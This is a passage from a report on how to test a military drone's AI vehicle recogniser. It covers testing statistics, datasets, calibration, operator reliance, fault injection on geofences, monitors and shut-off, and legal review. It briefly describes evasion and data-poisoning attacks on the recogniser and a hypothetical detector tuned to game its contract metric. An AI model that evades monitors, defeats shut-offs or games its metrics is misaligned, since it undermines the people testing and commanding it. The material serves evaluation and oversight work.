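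Setting a separate threshold for each condition makes the test much harder for good systems to pass. If an office requires 299 trials without a miss in each of ten conditions, a recogniser must complete 2,990 trials without a miss. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every condition, ten times better than required, would pass all ten tests only about 5% of the time. Offices will usually have to choose a few conditions that matter most for the mission and allow some misses in each.

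Approving officials should also see more than the overall score. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023), research for the Pentagon's operational test office, warns that accuracy, precision and recall hide key aspects of a model's behaviour. The research team gave image classifiers known weaknesses and asked people to choose the model that best suited a stated use. Both groups saw the same numerical scores, but one also saw a matrix of the models' mistakes and the other a visualisation made with t-SNE. The group with the matrix chose the right model more often, although participants said they had relied on the numbers. This was a small pilot, so the result is preliminary.

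### Images from the same flight

The formula for a failure-free test assumes that the trials are independent, but aerial photographs often aren't. If the recogniser finds a tank in one frame, it will very likely find it again in the next frame, where the light and background are the same, so the second frame adds little evidence.

Suppose the team has 300 images, ten from each of 30 flights. A correlation, *r*, measures how alike the results within a flight are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if the recogniser always gets all ten images right or all ten wrong. The usual correction for *m* images per flight divides the total number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 300 images provide about as much information as 81 independent ones.

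If the recogniser missed nothing in those images, the team might claim a miss rate below 1%, but with 81 independent trials the bound is about 3.6%. The correction is only approximate for a run without misses, because statisticians derived it for averages. Taking more pictures on the same flights would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 flights can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent images, however many the team takes. To get the equivalent of 299 independent images, the team would need 111 flights with ten images each, or 299 with one each.

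Even separate flights may have a lot in common if they all take place over one training area in one week with the same three tanks. If the test has no misses, the team can't estimate the correlation from it, because there are no misses to compare. The team then has to use results from an earlier test or assume a value.

The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each decision by a safety monitor as an independent trial, but acknowledge that successive decisions may be linked and that independence is "only approximate, at best". They recommend checking how much the conclusion changes if the assumption is wrong. A military test team could do this by reporting its bound for several plausible correlations between trials.

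### Rare targets and false alarms

When targets are rare, a recogniser with very low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

Suppose the recogniser has a recall (also called sensitivity) of 99%. Its specificity is also 99%, meaning that it correctly draws no box in 99% of images without a vehicle. On a long patrol over mostly empty country, one image in 1,000 contains an armoured vehicle. For 100,000 images, the expected results are:

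| | Box drawn | No box drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with a vehicle | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 images without a vehicle | 999 | 98,901 |

The operator sees 1,098 boxes, of which 99 contain a vehicle, so about 9% of the alarms are true. In a test set where half the images contained vehicles, 99% of the same recogniser's alarms would be true. A threshold for precision, the share of alarms that are true, therefore means little unless the master plan also states how common vehicles are in the test and how common they will be on patrol.

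For half the alarms on this patrol to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 empty images with no false alarms. Collecting that many is probably feasible, since empty countryside is easy to photograph, but the images would still have to include the tractors, sheds and rocks that might cause false alarms.

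Overall accuracy is an even worse criterion here. The recogniser in the table is correct on 99% of the images, but a useless program that never drew a box would be correct on 99.9%.

Salako and Muhammad studied a related problem, in which records count failures without giving their type. In one of their examples, a log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor includes two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A less detailed log would show only that there were four failures. They found that evaluators who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to allow for the missing detail. Field records from the drone would have a further gap. An operator who looks at a false alarm can report it, but if the recogniser and the operator both miss a tank, there may be no record that the tank was there.

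### Failures too rare to demonstrate

A miss rate of 1% may be acceptable in a drone whose operator checks every sighting. Other functions, such as the flight controls of an airliner, need failure rates millions of times lower, and no practical amount of testing can demonstrate rates that low.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement will run for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, a test that ends at the first failure leaves a large chance of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good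 one.

Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line to predict the rate after further repairs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded repairs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run two separately written programs and rely on at least one being right. Two recognisers that each miss 1% of vehicles would together miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent. But recognisers trained on similar photographs may well fail on the same ones, and confirming the 0.01% directly would take the 29,956 trials that adding the second recogniser was meant to avoid.

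Butler and Finelli's conclusion has an exception that is relevant to the drone. If a system receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test, a short test can cover years of operation. In their example, a system with one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. Recognising still images has some of this advantage. But Butler and Finelli add that someone has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For the drone, people have to label the images.

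Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If evaluators know nothing about a program in advance and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Strigini (2025) recalls in *A brief update on inevitable doubt* that Littlewood had by then been asking for years how Airbus could claim as fact that it had met a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights.

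Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it matched the human rate, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Crashes and injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse on those measures.

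Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the first of those distances, reporting about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas up to June 2026. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, but Waymo collected most of it after putting the cars into service, so it doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release. The evidence also applies only to similar roads, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. An army can't collect comparable evidence in peacetime because it has no fleet in daily combat. An enemy that learns what the recogniser finds will also change how it hides its vehicles.

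Testing is much better at exposing bad systems than at showing that a system is safe enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and track tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The measured crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so a tester would expect a crash about every 330 miles. A short test can therefore be useful for rejecting systems, even where no feasible test could show that a system is safe enough.

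Difficulty with extreme cases is also a poor reason to avoid numbers altogether. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, argues that measuring software reliability helps to show that risks are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", a British test for whether further safety measures are worth their cost. Ashmore shows that the measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is always practical. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a supplier who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

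### Bringing in earlier evidence

The failure-free formula leaves out everything that evaluators knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message from someone who co-wrote a later analysis of the car problem, objects that nobody would develop a self-driving car without extensive precautions. It argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to the confidence people already had.

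Bayesian methods do this by starting with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. Suppose evaluators think there are only two possibilities: the recogniser misses either 0.1% of vehicles or 2%. Based on earlier tests, they give the better figure a probability of 70%. The recogniser then finds 100 vehicles in a row. The good version would do this 90% of the time and the bad one 13% of the time. The updated probability that the recogniser is good is:

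(0.7 × 0.90) / (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.13) ≈ 94%

Evaluators who started out 30% confident would be only about 75% confident after the same test. They would need 198 clean trials to become 95% confident, while the more optimistic group would need 110. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the approving official accepts the prior. The criterion still looks numerical, but expert opinion may now determine part of the number. According to the message, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

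Freeman and Kerr's team tried several Bayesian methods on published test data from the Stryker, a family of US Army armoured vehicles. They used developmental test results to help estimate how the vehicles would perform in operational tests. Because the two kinds of test have different conditions, analysts can give the earlier data less weight. They can choose the weight themselves or treat it as an unknown and estimate it from the data, which requires fewer assumptions but much more computation. For the drone, the weight could decide the result. Summer photographs might deserve nearly full weight for a summer exercise and hardly any for a winter one, and the programme office has an interest in a high figure.

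The team also examined whether testers could stop early once the results were clear enough, and calculated how many miles this would have saved for each Stryker variant. This could free up money for untested conditions. However, a rule that lets testers stop after any mile gives a bad system many chances to pass on a short run of good results. An office should simulate the rule beforehand to find out how often it would pass a system that ought to fail.

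Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad use and extend, is a more cautious approach. Evaluators state only what they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident that the recogniser meets its target. They then consider every prior consistent with that statement and report the least favourable conclusion. This stops them from adding convenient assumptions, but they still have to justify the 80% figure.

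Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues that applies the approach to releasing self-driving cars in stages. Evaluators calculate how likely a small fleet is to run without a failure over a limited future period, and allow more use as safe operation accumulates. Early in a release, they can support this claim much more easily than a claim that the failure rate will be tiny over the system's whole life. With the drone, the army could issue ten aircraft to one platoon for a month and check a sample of the video for missed vehicles before supplying a battalion.

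## Criteria that current tests can measure

A test team can put a statistical bound on the rate of any failure it can count. For the drone, the team can count missed vehicles, false alarms, mistakes that the operator accepts, and stop commands that fail. How well each count predicts performance in real use depends on the data, the test conditions and the people who took part.

The main American standard is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as the drone's recogniser, and excludes generative AI. The manual sets no pass marks, but test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and each programme must work out what else its mission requires. Like the rules for master plans, the manual calls for risks to be quantified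 only "where possible", and it doesn't specify who decides that a risk can't be quantified. An office could use the phrase to avoid a difficult measurement, so the approving official should ask for a reason whenever a report describes a risk only in words.

The manual lists tests that a team may run on the model alone, but for the complete system it requires testers to examine how the model interacts with the other components and with the people who use it. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit smaller hardware. For example, the recogniser might find 95% of vehicles on the developers' computers but only 90% after compression for the drone's small processor. If the radio link then loses a tenth of the boxes on the way to the operator, the operator sees boxes on only 81% of the vehicles, even though the laboratory figure was correct.

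### Four kinds of dataset

The manual separates the data for a model into four sets:

| Dataset | Use | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measuring operational performance | No |

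The independent test set may not share any item with the other three. It should represent real operations and include familiar and new kinds of input, and some faulty ones. The images may be real, synthetic or both. The operational test agency withholds the set from the developers. Under the manual, the set is expected to grow over time.

A team could follow the rule against shared items and still get a misleading result. If one frame from a flight is in the training set and the next, nearly identical frame is in the independent set, the recogniser can score well on the second frame because it was trained on the first. The team should therefore assign whole flights, and preferably whole locations, to one set or the other.

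An independent test set also becomes less independent with use. If the testers report that the recogniser struggles with vehicles under nets, the developers will add more pictures of such vehicles to the training data. After several rounds, they will have adapted the model to the test set without seeing it. The team can limit this problem by adding new test images for each round and reporting the results on them separately.

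### Task performance

Recall (the share of real vehicles found) and precision (the share of the recogniser's boxes that contain a vehicle) are the easiest criteria to measure. People label the vehicles in the independent images, and the team compares the labels with the boxes. The team must decide beforehand how closely a box must fit a vehicle to count as a match, because a looser rule improves both figures.

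Developers can usually raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse, by changing the confidence threshold at which the recogniser draws a box. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a hypothetical chemical agent detector whose contract rewards successful detection. The developers train it to miss as few attacks as possible, with little regard for false alarms, and it may then raise so many that it is useless on a mission.

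The guidebook also warns against relying on the F1 score, a common measure that gives precision and recall equal weight. A recogniser with 95% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of about 87%, and so does one with 80% precision and 95% recall. The first misses one vehicle in five and the second misses one in twenty. A reconnaissance platoon would probably prefer the second, despite its extra false alarms. It is better to ask the platoon which errors it can tolerate, then set separate thresholds for precision and recall.

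Overall recall doesn't show which types of vehicle the recogniser misses. Suppose one vehicle in twenty is an air-defence vehicle. A recogniser that finds half of these and 98% of the others has an overall recall of about 96%, but its errors could endanger a helicopter crew relying on the platoon's reports. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors, which in this case means reporting recall for each type of vehicle.

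Calibration is how well the recogniser's confidence scores match its actual success rate. If it gives 100 boxes a score of 80%, about 80 of them should contain a vehicle. To measure this, the team groups the boxes by score and checks each group against the labels:

| Recogniser's score | Boxes | Boxes with a vehicle | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
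| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% | 10 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes, is 8 points. This recogniser is most overconfident where its scores are highest, and there an operator is also least likely to double-check the result. The manual doesn't mention calibration by name, but an office should measure it if operators see the scores or if the system uses them to trigger requests for help.

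A well-calibrated recogniser isn't necessarily useful. One that gave every box a score of 82% would be perfectly calibrated if 82% of its boxes contained a vehicle, but the scores wouldn't help the operator tell which boxes contained a vehicle. Calibration also doesn't account for vehicles that the recogniser didn't box. Scores that are accurate in summer can be far too high in winter.

### Robustness to new conditions and to deception

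To measure robustness, the team repeats a test under changed conditions and records how far performance falls. The team can start inexpensively by adding artificial fog to existing photographs in small steps. The vehicles and the background stay the same, so any drop in recall is due to the added fog. Artificial fog may not look the way real fog does to the camera, so the team still needs some flights in real fog to check the result.

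The guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Unlike an engine, a learned model can easily fail between two conditions where it works well. The recogniser might find 95% of vehicles from heights of 100 and 300 metres, but only 60% from 200 metres because of how the software resizes images taken at that height.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends automated tools that search a simulation for conditions where performance changes sharply. Testers can then fly the real drone in those conditions. The search can show where the recogniser fails, but not how often it will fail in service, because it concentrates on difficult conditions. If it finds 40 failures in 500 simulated flights, the team should not report a failure rate of 8%. The search can also miss weaknesses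 that the simulation doesn't reproduce.

An enemy will also try to deceive the recogniser. The manual requires tests of several kinds of attack as part of "live fire" testing, which covers how well a system survives enemy action. In an evasion attack, the enemy might paint a tank so that the recogniser mistakes it for a farm building. In data poisoning, someone adds mislabelled pictures to the training data. The manual also covers interrogation, in which an attacker queries a system to get information from it.

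The usual measure is how often an attack succeeds, given a stated amount of effort and knowledge of the model. For the painted tanks, the team should compare the special pattern with ordinary camouflage, which also makes vehicles harder to find. If the recogniser misses 30 of 200 tanks in ordinary camouflage and 90 of 200 in the special pattern, the pattern accounts for about 60 of the 90 misses. A low success rate applies only to the attacks that the team tried, and an enemy may soon find a better one.

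### Data readiness and the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which officials approve a system, so the test data should cover it. The manual requires test agencies to define what counts as adequate testing and suggests two kinds of measure. One measures how much the test set differs from the training set. The other checks whether the data include the combinations of features that occur in real operations.

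Suppose the drone's envelope has three kinds of light, four of weather, four of ground and three of concealment, which makes 144 possible combinations. Collecting enough pictures of every combination would take a long time, so the team might begin with pairs of conditions, such as fog with forest or snow with nets. There are 73 possible pairs. If the test set contains pictures of 66 of them, it covers about 90%, and the team can list the seven missing pairs for the approving official.

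Testers can measure how many pairs of conditions a test set covers, but this measurement is easy to overrate. A single photograph covers a pair, although it provides almost no evidence about the error rate. A set can include every pair but lack a combination of three conditions, such as a vehicle under a net in fog at dusk. The calculation also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as low sun on wet mud.

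The guidebook on AI-enabled systems tells testers to check that labels are accurate and relevant to the mission, and that nobody has tampered with the data. One simple way to check accuracy is to have a second group label a sample of the images without seeing the original labels. If the groups disagree about 4% of the vehicles, a measured miss rate of 2% is unreliable until someone settles the disputed cases.

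The guidebook also warns that a model can learn patterns that exist only in synthetic images. It suggests comparing the statistical structure of real and synthetic data. A large difference is a warning sign, but a close match does not guarantee that the recogniser will work on real vehicles. The team should therefore report results on real images separately.

### Operator and recogniser together

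The drone's operator is supposed to catch the recogniser's mistakes. Suppose the recogniser labels every image "vehicle" or "no vehicle" and gets 2% of the labels wrong. The operator then looks at each image and accepts or rejects its label. If the operator accepts one wrong label in ten, the remaining error rate is 2% × 0.1, or 0.2%. If the operator accepts four in ten, it is 2% × 0.4, or 0.8%, four times as high with the same recogniser.

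Operators can also overrule correct labels. In this example 98% of the labels are correct, so an operator who wrongly rejects 1% of them adds errors on 0.98% of all images. If that operator also catches nine in ten of the recogniser's errors, the total error rate is 1.18%, not 0.2%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how people use AI, recommends measuring both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

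The calculation also assumes that the operator looks at every image, but an operator watching for boxes may never examine an image without one. The 0.2% figure could then be about right for false alarms but much too low for missed vehicles.

### When the same fog misleads both

Multiplying the two error rates works only if the operator is equally good at catching errors in all conditions. Fog makes it harder for the recogniser to identify vehicles and for the operator to spot the recogniser's mistakes.

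Suppose a tenth of the images are foggy. The recogniser gets 1% of clear images wrong and 11% of foggy ones, which averages 2%. In a separate test, the team gives the operator wrong labels on a random selection of images. The operator accepts 5% of the wrong labels on clear images and 55% on foggy ones, which averages 10%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.2% again. But for 20,000 images, the expected results are:

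| | Images | Recogniser's errors | Errors the operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18,000 | 180 | 9 |
| Foggy | 2,000 | 220 | 121 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | 130 |

The remaining error rate is 130 in 20,000, or 0.65%, more than three times the estimate. In fog it is about 6%. The estimate is too low because the operator's test spread the wrong labels evenly, but the recogniser makes more than half its mistakes in fog.

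The team can avoid this by measuring how often operators accept the recogniser's real mistakes, in the conditions where they occur. A mistake invented by a tester may also be easier to spot than a real one. A box around an empty field looks obviously wrong, but a box around a tractor with a long exhaust pipe may not.

### Experiments on reliance

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 people on a virtual-reality task much like the drone operator's. One of the researchers works at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. Participants watched a landscape from a simulated drone and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. A marker over each object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and participants had 2.5 seconds to respond. They knew the AI could be wrong.

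In poor light, individuals were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 43.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers also combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. These teams were right 99.0% of the time when the AI was right and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. Adding reviewers normally reduces error because different people make different mistakes, but here they had all seen the same misleading marker, so it didn't help.

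If operators accepted wrong labels at this rate, the recogniser's 2% error rate would fall only to about 1.1%. This figure shouldn't be applied directly to a real drone, whose operator may have much longer than 2.5 seconds and can fly back for another look. The sample was also small, and the team results were calculated by computer rather than observed. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a second or third reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

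*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports more encouraging results from future officers. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

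The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this because the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and already knew more about AI.

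An office couldn't use the 8.3% as the acceptance rate in the drone calculation. The figure counts only cadets who changed their answer, not those who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Unlike the cadets, the drone's operator sees the box before committing to an answer. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert.

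Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably much too high. The paper describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 516 trials for cadets is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore come from participants who already agreed with the AI and so kept their answers.

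Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. This response is reasonable, but it means that approving a system may itself make operators rely on it more. Operators in the operational test should therefore hear the same description of the recogniser that units will receive later.

A more accurate recogniser could have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-relied on consistently accurate automation more than on automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the recogniser's error rate from 2% to 1%, but operators relax and accept 50% of its errors instead of 20%. The rate of errors that operators miss would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%. The team therefore has to test the operators again after a major improvement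 to the model.

If a recogniser gives operators explanations for its answers, the office should test that feature like any other change to the system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations did not improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

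A good test of the drone would compare operators alone, the recogniser alone, and both together on the same flights. If the combination does no better than the operators alone, there is little reason to field the recogniser unless it saves them time or effort. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends testing with representative soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked crews. It lists established measures of workload and trust, but says that measures of how well people and machines work together are still incomplete.

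### Testing mitigations by injecting faults

An official may approve an imperfect recogniser because other measures limit the harm it can do. These mitigations also need testing. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a problem and observe whether the mitigation responds. The autonomous systems guidebook recommends a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override the controls. It also recommends an emergency stop to protect the test crew.

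Many mitigations use what both guidebooks call runtime assurance. A monitor checks the system during operation and switches to a simpler, more dependable fallback when it detects trouble. The fallback can be another program or a person. Testers have to measure how often the monitor fails to act when it should, and how often it acts when nothing is wrong. A unit may disable a monitor that intervenes needlessly too often.

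#### A geographic limit

Suppose officials have approved the drone for one valley, and its software must turn it back at the edge. On a normal flight the limit will probably work, because the drone's position data is accurate. Testers learn more by corrupting that data. They might shift the reported position by two metres per second for 100 seconds, leaving it 200 metres from the drone's true location. They could also cut the satellite signal, load an outdated map or fly with a strong tailwind.

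For each fault, the team records how far the drone crosses the line and how long it takes to return. It also counts the flights on which the drone turns back too early. The team can run most cases in simulation, then fly some of them with a temporary boundary well inside the test range, where a crossing does no harm. A geographic limit can keep the drone in the approved valley, but it doesn't account for conditions there, such as snow, so officials need a separate check if their approval also depends on the weather.

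#### An abstention rule

Under an abstention rule, the recogniser gives no answer when it is too uncertain and passes the image to the operator. Suppose that without the rule it labels 10,000 images and gets 200 wrong. With the rule, it passes 1,000 of them to the operator, including 150 of the 200 it got wrong. It makes 50 errors on the other 9,000, an error rate of about 0.6%.

That figure overstates the rule's benefit, because someone still has to judge the 1,000 difficult images. If the operator gets 10% of them wrong, that adds 100 errors, for a total of 150. The rule then reduces the overall error rate from 2% to 1.5%, but the operator has to examine 1,000 more images without help. The test report should include all of these figures.

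To test the rule with faults, the team can smear the lens, freeze the video or show the recogniser a kind of vehicle that was not in its training data. Freezing the video is particularly useful because the recogniser may assign high confidence to a clear image of a tank that the drone passed a minute ago, so a rule based only on confidence won't detect the fault.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Neither system was a military image recogniser, but a difference of that size would noticeably affect a platoon's workload.

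#### A handover to the operator

If the recogniser stops working, the operator has to search the video by eye. The team can switch the recogniser off without warning at different points in a flight, including late in a long shift, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and start searching. At 15 metres per second, a delay of 20 seconds leaves 300 metres of ground unsearched. The team should also count the vehicles that the operator finds after taking over, because a tired operator may take over quickly and still miss half of them.

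The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A loss of power is easy to notice. A harder test is to keep the recogniser running but make it miss every vehicle in one corner of the picture, because this fault triggers no alarm.

Experts can find some handover problems by examining the procedures before a flight. The autonomous systems guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team mapped who or what controlled each function, then asked how a command could cause harm if it was missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. The aircraft had already gone through the required safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the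 manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might not have been safe. The number of issues found depends on the experts involved and doesn't measure risk, but the findings show that a handover can seem adequate in the written procedures and still have serious faults.

#### A shut-off

A shut-off test should measure how often the stop command works, how long it takes and what state it leaves the system in. Stopping the recogniser is fairly harmless because the operator still has the video, but stopping the drone's motors over a village could be dangerous, so the safe response there may be to fly home or land in an empty field. The manual also mentions returning to an earlier version of the software. Testers should check that the old version loads on the current hardware and still performs as it did.

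Testers should send the stop command while the system is under strain, such as when the processor is overloaded, the software is restarting or the radio link is weak. If the shut-off runs on the same computer as the recogniser, a single crash can disable both. Testers can check for this by crashing the computer and then trying to stop the system.

Testers also need to inject faults in combination. A jammer may block the satellite signal and the operator's radio link at the same time, so that the drone loses track of the boundary while nobody can order it to stop. If they test each fault separately, the geographic limit and the shut-off could both pass, and the drone could still fly out of the valley when an enemy jams both signals.

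## Criteria that resist measurement

Some criteria are hard to test only because someone worded them badly. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems complains that requirements are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Better wording can fix many of these. "The drone must fly safely near people" becomes testable once the office specifies a minimum height and distance. Other criteria stay difficult however carefully the office writes them, for one or more of these reasons:

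| Why the criterion resists numbers | Example | Usual numerical stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| The standard is a value judgement | Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | A ceiling on expected civilian deaths |
| No agreed right answer exists | Is the man on the roof a lawful target? | Agreement with a panel of lawyers |
| An opponent will invent new situations | Will the recogniser withstand deception? | The share of known tricks it withstands |
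| The quality lies in an organisation's conduct | Would the programme office act on a warning? | The number of completed reviews |
| The quality lies in a person's understanding | Do operators know when to doubt the recogniser? | Scores on a questionnaire |

The most important of these criteria concern weapons, but the surveillance drone is unarmed, so suppose the army also plans an armed version with a small missile that the recogniser helps to aim.

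### Legal standards for weapons

The most relevant rules in the law of armed conflict are distinction and proportionality, both set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

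Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty and must carry out these weapons reviews. The United States never ratified it but reviews weapons under its own policy. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, the department's General Counsel helps coordinate the legal review of autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

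Test results are useful in such a review. If the armed drone's recogniser mistook one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, the lawyers would have good reason to object. But the law doesn't give a maximum error rate, so they would still have to decide whether one in a thousand was acceptable.

Proportionality is harder to turn into a release criterion because it has to be judged for each attack. Firing a missile at a tank could be lawful in an empty field and unlawful beside a crowded market. Reviewers can't judge every future attack in advance, but they can ask whether the weapon gives commanders what they need to judge proportionality, such as a predictable blast radius and a reliable way to call off the missile. Testers can measure both. An office that writes "complies with the law of war" into its test master plan should therefore separate the properties of the weapon that it can test before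 release from the commander's duties, which can't be tested then.

### When the standard is a value judgement

Suppose two commanders are considering a strike on an air-defence vehicle parked near a farmhouse. They agree that there is a 20% chance that a family of five is inside and would be killed, and they agree on how much safer the strike would make their helicopters. One thinks the expected harm is excessive and the other doesn't. A better sensor could replace the 20% with a more accurate figure, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

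The usual numerical substitute for "excessive" is a ceiling on expected civilian deaths. US forces have used such a ceiling to decide which strikes needed a more senior officer's approval, which is a sensible use for it. It is a poor definition of "excessive", however, because it leaves out the military advantage. In the farmhouse case the expected number of deaths is one (20% of five), which a commander might accept to protect a dozen helicopter crews but not to destroy an empty lorry. Using the average also obscures the fact that the strike would kill either nobody or a whole family.

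A government can still choose a limit, for example by forbidding strikes with more than a 5% chance of killing a civilian. Its forces could then compare each strike's estimated risk with that limit. But no current or future test method can determine whether the limit should be 5% rather than 1% or 10%.

Browne and Bailey's alignment criterion, that a system does what its commander intends, has the same difficulty and a second one that may be temporary. Testers could count how often the system makes the choice its commander would have made, but commanders want subordinates to depart from the plan when circumstances change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that reorders priorities during an operation. Testers can't tell from the system's output alone whether it has responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the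 commander's intent. Better records of what led to each change might solve this, but someone would still have to decide how much initiative is too much.

### When no agreed right answer exists

To score a recogniser, testers need to know what each picture showed. They can usually tell a tank from a tractor by inspecting it in person, but people are harder to classify. A man on a roof with a phone may be directing artillery or calling a relative. Even complete information doesn't always settle the correct label, because lawyers disagree about some cases, such as whether a civilian who drives ammunition to the front is taking a direct part in hostilities.

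Researchers have begun to test language models on legal problems of this sort. *WARBENCH* (2026) contains 136 military scenarios, including dilemmas about human shields, cultural sites and facilities that serve both civilians and soldiers. Any score on such dilemmas depends on whose answer counts as correct.

Evaluators can score a model against the majority view of an expert panel, but a single agreement rate may be misleading. Suppose ten military lawyers judge 100 cases. They are unanimous on 60 and split six to four on the other 40. One model matches the panel on all the unanimous cases and on half of the split ones. Another matches the majority on every split case but gets 20 of the unanimous ones wrong. Both score 80%, but every lawyer on the panel would call 20 of the second model's answers wrong.

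Scoring the two groups separately is better. The plan can set a very strict threshold for the unanimous cases and require the system to refer the split ones to a person. Testers can then count how often the system does so. This makes part of the criterion measurable without assuming that the lawyers agree on every case.

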